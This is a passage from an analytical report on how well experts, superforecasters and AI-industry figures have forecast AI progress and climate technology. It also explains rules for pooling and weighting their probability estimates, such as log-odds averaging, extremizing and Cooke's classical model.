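*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes similar misses outside the tournament. In an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the true scores fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. A correction based on the researchers' first-year errors would therefore have been out of date by the second year.

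The experts were not better forecasters overall. On the questions that had resolved, the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts missed by more than the superforecasters on two climate questions, which helps explain how they could be better on AI and no better overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes, and experts 0.60 million.

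In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate specialists were mostly different people, but an official who had studied only the climate questions would have concluded that experts overestimate progress in their own field, and would then have adjusted the AI experts' forecasts in the wrong direction.

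Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule. An official should therefore record the trend forecast next to the experts' forecasts and check later whether the experts improved on it. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risk.

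### One year ahead, in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses.

Most of these forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical experts. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. If believing in fast AI progress makes people overestimate everything about AI, the effect should appear in their forecasts.

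| Quantity, end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
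| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | −0.64 |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.18 |

The errors in the last column use log-odds for percentages and the logarithm of the ratio for the rest. The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, and much better than those from 2022, except on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left, and suspects that some respondents ignored the trend and others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

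Some of the apparent error comes from how it was measured. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, which changed the error from −0.27 to −0.57. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model's results on five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have scored higher. The organisers also updated some of the starting values several weeks into the survey, after OpenAI's o3 model set new records, so not everyone forecast from the same starting values.

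The miss on SWE-bench Verified is the hardest to interpret. Forecasters predicted higher scores than models reached, which puzzled Epoch AI because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that models kept failing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. The forecasters may have been nearly right about the models' abilities and overshot because they didn't account for the faulty tests.

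Forecasters underestimated revenue, and no such excuse applies. The starting value of $4.7 billion relied on an August figure for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct starting value, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing by a factor of 4.8 in a year, which even people unusually bullish about AI had not expected.

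The respondents were equally wrong about public concern, but this time their forecasts were too high. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue within the year. Epoch AI compares this to technologists' familiar mistake of overestimating how much everyone else cares. It also warns that many respondents probably just picked a round number like 1% or 2%.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

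Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate, though a single event is limited evidence that it was too low.

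The respondents' reasons are better evidence than the number. Many argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they were wrong to expect that models would not give much help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated uplift. The official should be careful with the outcome, because a company may raise its own rating as a precaution, before anyone has shown that a novice with the model could do real harm.

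### Early results from the standing panel

The LEAP panel should eventually produce the best record, but few of its questions have resolved. The early results suggest underestimates, but the early-resolution trap produces the same pattern.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's forecasts of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The best score for 2026 can't be lower than that, so the median expert's 2026 forecast was too low by at least 1.11 in log-odds.

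Those results are less dramatic in light of a reader's comment beneath them. The hard section had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that can solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time by luck, and luck raises the best of many models' scores more than it raises a single score. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

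The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In April 2026 the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time means doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was nearly all the growth the panel expected for the year, and the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the result was already within the range of its panel's forecasts.

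These two questions don't show that the panel underestimates AI in general. The panelists also forecast jobs, growth and dozens of other things, and for most of those, no early result could have shown that they expected too much.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People have also overestimated AI. METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still thought it had, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

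This result is a good reason to distrust surveys in which lab staff estimate their own uplift. But the developers knew their projects very well and were using tools from early 2025, and the result has not held up well since.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. The AI Futures forecasters used these estimates as uplift figures of about 1.2 and 1.04.

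METR does not trust the new numbers either, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial could miss much of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and two take 2 hours each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer holds back those two tasks, the measured saving would be 10%.

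Other problems made the data worse. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR required them to do without AI.

METR thinks developers were probably getting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. Developers clearly overestimated how much AI sped them up in early 2025, but there is no reliable measure of their error for 2026. An official who discounts today's self-reports by the 2025 error is assuming that the error has stayed the same even though the tools have changed greatly.

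### Scenarios graded by their authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then quickly advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each prediction, the group measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario has something happening after 12 months and it takes 18, the pace is two-thirds.

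Overall, the group put the pace at about 65% of what it had predicted. That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group did not want to dominate the result.

The parts disagree a good deal more than the total suggests:

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
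- **Revenue.** The scenario gave the leading company $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario had put in June.
- **Time horizon.** Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph it had published, which contained an error.

The grades in such a record can depend on which version of a forecast the grader picks. In the time-horizon entry, the same progress counts as either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on the version.

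Uplift was the worst category. The AI Futures Project told readers in a reply that it had made its starting estimate before METR's first trial came out, and that it now thought the estimate was too high. Its best guess for uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. The group was wrong about the level of uplift but perhaps much less wrong about its growth, so it conceded that the grade was arguably unfair. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, it said that revenue had moved even further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

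An official in early 2026 might have concluded that this group predicts progress about a third too fast, and lengthened all its timelines to match. The group had been moving its dates later during 2025, but by November 2026 METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress had led it to move them earlier again. Nobody yet knows whether that second change was a mistake, but a correction based on the old forecasts would not have predicted it.

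Examining a model's inputs separately can show why its forecast missed. In an earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, estimated when there would be enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to Scott Alexander's review of that work, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, so this error alone was enough to throw off the estimate. Cotra later came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey, so the miss can hardly be blamed on poor forecasting ability.

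Some forecasts are wrong about what will happen, not just how fast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by an independent writer, grades the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly released models would fade, an error that moving the essay's dates earlier or later wouldn't fix.

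### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Company leaders rarely make their bold forecasts precise enough to grade. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make this forecast testable in its late 2025 post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Redwood took powerful AI to mean systems that could do AI research, the remote scientific work of most companies and laboratories, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, all with virtually no human help. The forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027.

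Redwood put the chance of success at about 6%. Anthropic never gave a number, and its phrases ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Redwood assumed Anthropic meant about 50%.

Those two numbers determine how much we can learn from the outcome. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, Anthropic will have given that result a 50% chance and Redwood 94%. An official who had trusted them equally should then trust Redwood's view about twice as much as Anthropic's. That is a modest change, so the failed forecast would embarrass Anthropic but would be only weak evidence about its judgement. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the official should trust Anthropic's view about eight times as much as Redwood's, because Anthropic gave that result a 50% chance and Redwood only 6%.

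Waiting until July 2027 is also not very useful for someone who has to decide in 2026, so Redwood worked backwards to what should happen before then. It shortened the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI speeds up the company's research engineers by 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September, and can do virtually all of their work by December.

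Nobody can measure uplift. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4 in April 2026, which was well ahead of the schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo settled on a factor of 2, which was roughly on schedule if it describes the same month. Whether Anthropic was on schedule therefore depends on how far one believes its staff.

Redwood's own case for doubt is also somewhat weaker now. It rested mainly on METR's trend, which projected a time horizon of about 3 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached that in May. Full automation of research engineering would still require a far longer time horizon, so the sceptics may well be right about 2027, but they underestimated progress in 2026.

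The clearest miss by a lab leader is a smaller forecast, Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September of that year. Redwood Research judged that this had not come true, though the details are messy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of the company's merged code in May 2026 at over 80%, so even at Anthropic the forecast seems to have been at least eight months late. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. Staff had reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it was probably already writing most of their code.

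### Why one discount for AI experts won't work

Sorted by group and quantity, the errors look like this.

| Forecasters | Quantity | Time ahead | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI benchmarks and olympiad | Up to 3 years | Far too low |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Same | Up to 3 years | Too low |
| Both groups, 2022 | Climate technology | About 2 years | Too high |
| AI Digest respondents | AI benchmarks | 1 year | Small or mixed, except Cybench (too low) |
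| AI Digest respondents | AI company revenue | 1 year | Too low by half |
| AI Digest respondents | Public concern | 1 year | Far too high |
| Developers, early 2025 | Own speed with AI | None | Too high |
| *AI 2027* authors | Uplift | Under 1 year | Too high |
| Amodei, 2025 | Share of code written by AI | 3 to 6 months | Too high |

A correction based on one group's errors can make another group's forecasts worse. Someone who knew only the developers' record might decide that people close to AI exaggerate, and halve their forecasts. Doing this to the AI Digest respondents' revenue forecast would have cut it from $16 billion to $8 billion, when the answer was $30.4 billion. Raising every forecast, based only on the 2022 tournament, would have made Amodei's 90% even less accurate.

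Averaging all the errors is no better, because misses in opposite directions cancel out. The seven signed errors in the AI Digest survey average −0.08, but their average size, ignoring signs, is 0.58. A single correction for the whole group would have been close to zero and left the forecasts almost unchanged.

Forecasts about subjects other than AI can also be biased. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

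The official therefore has to choose the relevant rows based on how the coding milestone is defined. If it is a score on a test, the benchmark rows apply, and they suggest that the superforecasters' 15% is too low. If it is a company being able to do without its engineers, the rows on uplift and developers' speed are more relevant, and people have tended to expect too much on those measures.

The table has no row for the lab staff's 70% because none of these studies scores the forecasts of ordinary lab staff as a separate group. Amodei is one man speaking in public, and the developers in METR's trials worked on open-source projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of who was accurate. If the official put a dozen such questions to all three groups now, some of the outcomes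 would be known well before the end of 2028.

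## Combining the estimates

A dozen short-term questions would take months or years to resolve, and the official may need a single probability before then. The official can get one by pooling, which means combining several people's estimates by a stated rule. It is best to choose the rule before seeing the estimates, because afterward it is tempting to pick the one that gives the most convenient number.

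### Four pooling rules

The n forecasts are p₁, ..., pₙ, and their log-odds are L₁, ..., Lₙ. In the example, n is 3, the forecasts are 70%, 30% and 15%, and the log-odds are +0.85, −0.85 and −1.73.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + ... + pₙ) / n | 38.3% |
| Median | The middle forecast | 30% |
| Average of log-odds | L̄ = (L₁ + ... + Lₙ) / n, converted back by 1 / (1 + e^(−L̄)) | 35.9% |
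| Average of log-odds, extremized | 1 / (1 + e^(−aL̄)), here with a = 1.5 | 29.6% |

The average of the log-odds is −0.58, which converts to a probability of 35.9%. Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%. Here, multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 gives −0.87, or 29.6%.

The mean suits an official who thinks one of the three groups has the right probability but doesn't know which one. If each group has a one-third chance of being right, the probability of the milestone is the mean of their estimates, 38.3%.

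The mean does worse when everyone is estimating the same thing with some random error. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that if the best available estimate is 90%, a forecaster can overshoot by at most 10 points but undershoot by up to 90. Random errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%. Suppose the best estimate is 95% and three forecasters miss it by −2, 0 and +2 in log-odds. Their forecasts are 72%, 95% and 99.3%, so the mean is 89%, even though the errors cancel in log-odds. The median and the average of log-odds both give 95%.

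Averaging log-odds works well if errors are about equally likely in both directions on that scale, and it is a sensible default for combining the forecasts of a few careful people. But it gives very confident people a lot of influence. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead of 15%, the average of log-odds would fall to 9%, while the mean would still be 33%. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled forecast 0% whatever everyone else said, so the official needs to limit answers to a range such as 1% to 99%.

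The median ignores how far away the other answers are. Lab staff could raise their 70% to 99% and the median would stay at 30%. This is useful when there are fifty respondents and a few have misread the question. With only three forecasts, taking the median means adopting the outside experts' forecast.

The choice among these rules changes the result by less than nine percentage points. Leaving out the lab staff would lower the average of log-odds to 22%, and leaving out the superforecasters would raise it to 50%. So the official should worry more about whom to include and how to weight them than about which average to take.

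### Errors that forecasters share

People who forecast AI read the same benchmark results and look at the same METR graph, so when one is surprised, many others are too. The earlier formula for the error of an average, b² + s²/n, treats noise as independent from person to person, so it understates the error here.

Let b be the bias that all n forecasters share, v the variance of each forecaster's remaining error, and r the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The variance of their average adds up n terms of size v and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, and divides the total by n². After simplifying and adding the squared bias, the mean squared error of the average is

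b² + rv + (1 − r)v/n

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. For example, b might be 0.5, v might be 1 and r might be 0.3, all on the log-odds scale.

| Forecasters | Mean squared error | Typical miss | Typical miss if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.783 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.573 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.557 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

With 100 forecasters, the shared bias contributes 0.25 to the remaining squared error and the correlated errors contribute 0.30. Recruiting more people of the same kind could remove only the other 0.007. Ignoring the bias, the average of 100 forecasts with this correlation is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r), or about 3.3, independent ones.

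Averaging removes neither bias nor correlated errors. Unlike bias, correlated errors can change direction. Forecasters might all be too bullish in spring, after an impressive demonstration, and too bearish in autumn, after a disappointing release. With a long enough record, the official can estimate the bias and subtract it, but can't predict the direction of the next shared error. The best protection is to recruit people who get their information in different ways, which lowers r.

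### When extremizing helps and when it hurts

Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% can make it more accurate when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and each of three forecasters finds an independent clue that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Each correctly says 60%. Someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4 and say 77%. Averaging the three forecasts gives 60%, which is too cautious, while multiplying their average log-odds by three gives 77%.

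Now suppose all three forecasters found the same clue. They still say 60%, but this time 60% is right. Extremizing by three would again give 77%, which would be too high. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so to decide how much to extremize, the official also has to know how much of their evidence the forecasters share.

The argument matters in practice because forecasters seem to have different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) that differences in what people know often explain more of their disagreement than measurement error does.

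Baron and colleagues estimated the best factor from the first year of a forecasting tournament on international events, with about 2,000 participants. For each of 80 yes-or-no questions, they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the factor that gave the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome.

| Forecasts pooled | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
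|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, self-rated experts | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Median, self-rated experts | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Mean, non-experts | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Median, non-experts | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The mean needs more extremizing than the median because averaging also pulls it towards 50%. Experts' forecasts need less extremizing than non-experts', presumably because experts think they are missing less information and hedge less. Oddly, after Baron and colleagues extremized both groups' means, the non-experts' mean was more accurate than the experts'.

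These scores slightly overstate the method's accuracy, since the same questions were used to choose the factor and to score it. In other work the same group found cases where the best factor was below 1, probably because the forecasts were already far too extreme. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter rule of this type on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used methods. But the essay *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the factor is one more number to choose, and a factor that suits one set of questions may not suit another.

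For AI forecasts, the biggest problem is directional bias. Baron and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely on either side of the best estimate and say they see no reason to think otherwise, but an official who suspects bias has one. Suppose the best estimate is 50% but everyone leans low and says 30%. Extremizing by 1.5 turns 30% into 22%, and the error in log-odds grows from 0.85 to 1.27. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning olympiad gold by July 2025, which it did. Extremizing by 1.5 would have cut their forecast to 2.8%.

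The right starting point for extremizing may also not be 50%. It was 50% in the three-clue example because the event started at even odds. If milestones like the official's arrive on time in only 20% of cases, a pooled forecast of 35.9% means the forecasters have found evidence that this one will arrive on time. Extremizing away from 20% by the same factor raises the forecast to 46%, while extremizing away from 50% lowers it to 29.6%. The official would have to be confident about the starting point to know even whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

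Lab staff may well know things that the other groups don't, which is a reason to extremize a little. But most of the evidence about AI progress is public, and the official has no suitable record for choosing a factor. Any factor other than a = 1 would be hard to justify, so the pooled forecast stays at 35.9%.

### Weighting experts by their record

So far each forecast has counted equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the 1980s, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), its distinguishing idea is to treat each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which poor answers to the test questions can count against. The model works on quantities, such as a benchmark score or the cost of a task, so the official would have to ask about a number or a date instead of a yes-or-no milestone.

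1. **Seed questions.** The organiser writes perhaps ten questions from the experts' field whose answers the organiser knows, or will soon know, and the experts don't.
2. **Ranges.** For each question, every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Over many questions, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time.
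3. **Calibration score.** This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those percentages by at least as much through bad luck. With q questions, the organiser works out 2q × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), where sₖ is the share of truths that fell in each of the four intervals and pₖ is the share that should have. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts the result into a probability.
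4. **Information score.** The organiser works out Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/uₖ), where uₖ is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers, and averages it over the questions. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. **Cut-off and weights.** Anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. Everyone else's weight is proportional to calibration × information.
6. **Pooling.** The organiser takes the weighted mean of the experts' distributions for the question that actually matters.

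Here are two invented experts who each answer ten seed questions.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Truths in the four intervals, lowest first | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Share of plausible range inside the 90% range | Half | A tenth |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 99% | 1% |

The confident expert gives much more precise answers but is wrong far too often. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores rarely do, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. With a cut-off of 0.05, the confident expert would get no weight.

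*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 and reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting experts by performance produced more accurate and more informative pooled forecasts than weighting them equally. The scores also seem to reflect real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution beat their students on both scores when the questions were technical.

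But the same article criticises an influential comparison of 45 studies for testing the weights on the seed questions that had produced them. The comparison also scored each method by calibration × information, the same product used to set the weights. A method should do well on such a test even if it would not help with new questions.

A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and others to score the combined forecast. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* did this for forecasts of whether invasive fish would settle in Lake Erie. The performance-weighted forecast did somewhat worse on questions not used to set the weights, but it still beat equal weighting. This is encouraging, but it comes from one panel on one subject.

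Ten seed questions are also too few to judge an individual expert reliably. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The method can be useful without ranking everyone correctly, since identifying the worst performers may be enough. But if one expert gets 30% of the weight and another gets 20%, that is weak evidence that the first is the better forecaster.

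Seed questions about AI are rarely independent. An expert who fails to foresee one new model may get several of these questions wrong, and the usual formula counts each miss as separate evidence. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. In a crude version of that correction, if the confident expert's ten questions counted as only four independent ones, the calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.11, and the expert would pass the 0.05 cut-off.

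Good seed questions about AI are also scarce. AI experts usually know past benchmark scores, so organisers have to ask about results that aren't out yet and wait for them. Lab staff may know their own company's results before anyone else, so their answers would partly measure access rather than judgement. There may be no usable seed questions about the harms that worry governments most. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that these catastrophes haven't happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Organisers can also weight experts by how well they predict each other's answers, which requires no known outcomes but is a different kind of evidence.

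Equal weights are therefore the sensible starting point for the official's panel. After a dozen short-term questions, it would be reasonable to drop anyone whose ranges miss the actual outcome nearly every time, but not to fine-tune the other experts' weights.

### What averaging removes

The bias-information-noise (BIN) model measures how much bias, information and noise a set of forecasts contains. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Bias, Information, Noise* with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%.

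- **Information.** A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. These forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome.
- **Bias.** A forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 60% or 0%. The average is 30%, which is too high.
- **Noise.** A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one says 50% or 0%. The average is right, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

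One person's forecasts can contain both information and noise. Suppose someone hears the results of two tosses, only one of which belongs to the game, and forecasts 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is 25%, which matches the probability of the outcome, so there is no bias. The forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, and their covariance with the outcome is 0.0625. That covariance is the information, and the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

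The full model uses the same idea on an unbounded scale. It assumes that an event happens if a hidden, normally distributed variable Z* is above zero, and that each forecaster perceives a distorted version of it, Z:

- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Nobody observes Z or Z*, so the model estimates bias, information and noise from many forecasts and their outcomes. If forecasts are too high on average, the model counts the excess as bias. It counts variation that tracks the outcomes as information and the rest as noise. A single event isn't enough to separate the three. The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, which is doubtful for an adviser who exaggerates on purpose. It would count steady exaggeration as bias but could not distinguish it from an honest mistake.

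Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the model to compare pooling rules on four years of geopolitical forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, noise reduction improved the expected Brier score by 0.07, but averaging also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Averaging on the probit scale, a close relative of log-odds, avoided most of that worsening. Raising the number of forecasters from 5 to 75 helped only a little and did not reduce the bias.

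Two more elaborate methods, a Bayesian aggregator and a prediction market, also reduced bias and extracted more information. The aggregator estimates how much of the forecasters' disagreement is noise and how much comes from their knowing different things. In the market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Markets improved accuracy the most of the methods that needed no past results, although the comparison used only one year of data.

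A market or a Bayesian aggregator may not correct the biases of AI experts. In this study, the researchers worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and individual forecasts were too close to 50%. The Bayesian aggregator started from 50% and usually pushed the pooled forecast away from it, which was the right direction for that bias. If AI experts say 30% when they should say 50%, the same push makes their forecast worse. A market can do better if some traders know about the bias and bet against it, but not if they all share it.

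Simply averaging superforecasters' predictions worked about as well as any other method. Satopää and colleagues think this is because most of the disagreement among superforecasters was noise. When the researchers used past outcomes, nearly all the bias reduction came from recalibration, which adjusts new forecasts according to how earlier ones compared with the outcomes. Giving more weight to recent forecasts added some information. That should matter for AI, where forecasts can be out of date after three months.

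### Weighting by group

Suppose the official's 70% comes from 40 lab staff, the 30% from 10 outside experts and the 15% from 5 superforecasters. If everyone in a group gives the same answer and each person counts equally, averaging the log-odds gives a combined forecast of 58%. If the company then sends another 40 people who agree with the first 40, the combined forecast rises to 63%, although the official has learned almost nothing new.

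The official avoids this by pooling the answers within each group and then averaging the three results, so that each group counts once. The combined estimate is then 35.9% no matter how many lab staff take part.

The shared-error formula gives some support for weighting groups equally. Suppose that errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, errors in different groups are independent, and every forecaster's error has a variance of 1. The average of 40 lab staff then has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/40 = 0.51, compared with 0.55 for 10 outside experts and 0.60 for 5 superforecasters. The most accurate weights are proportional to one divided by these variances, which gives lab staff 36%, outside experts 33% and superforecasters 31%. Weighting each person equally would give lab staff 73%, which would be the most accurate weight only if all 55 people made independent errors.

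Group weights also let small groups influence the combined estimate. Staff of the leading AI companies and Nvidia made up only about 6% of the experts in LEAP's launch panel, so a simple average would give very little weight to whatever they knew.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to define the groups. If the official splits outside experts into academics and policy specialists, and both say 30%, that view now gets half the weight instead of a third, and the result falls to 34%. A former lab employee who now works at a charity could fit in either of two groups. With three groups, an expert who is the only member of one gets a third of the total weight. The official should decide on the groups and a minimum group size before anyone answers. If lab staff come from several companies, it makes sense to average within each company first.

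### When some experts may be trying to mislead

Robust aggregation pools forecasts so that a few extreme or dishonest ones can't move the result very far. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Winsorizing replaces those high and low forecasts with the nearest remaining value instead of dropping them.

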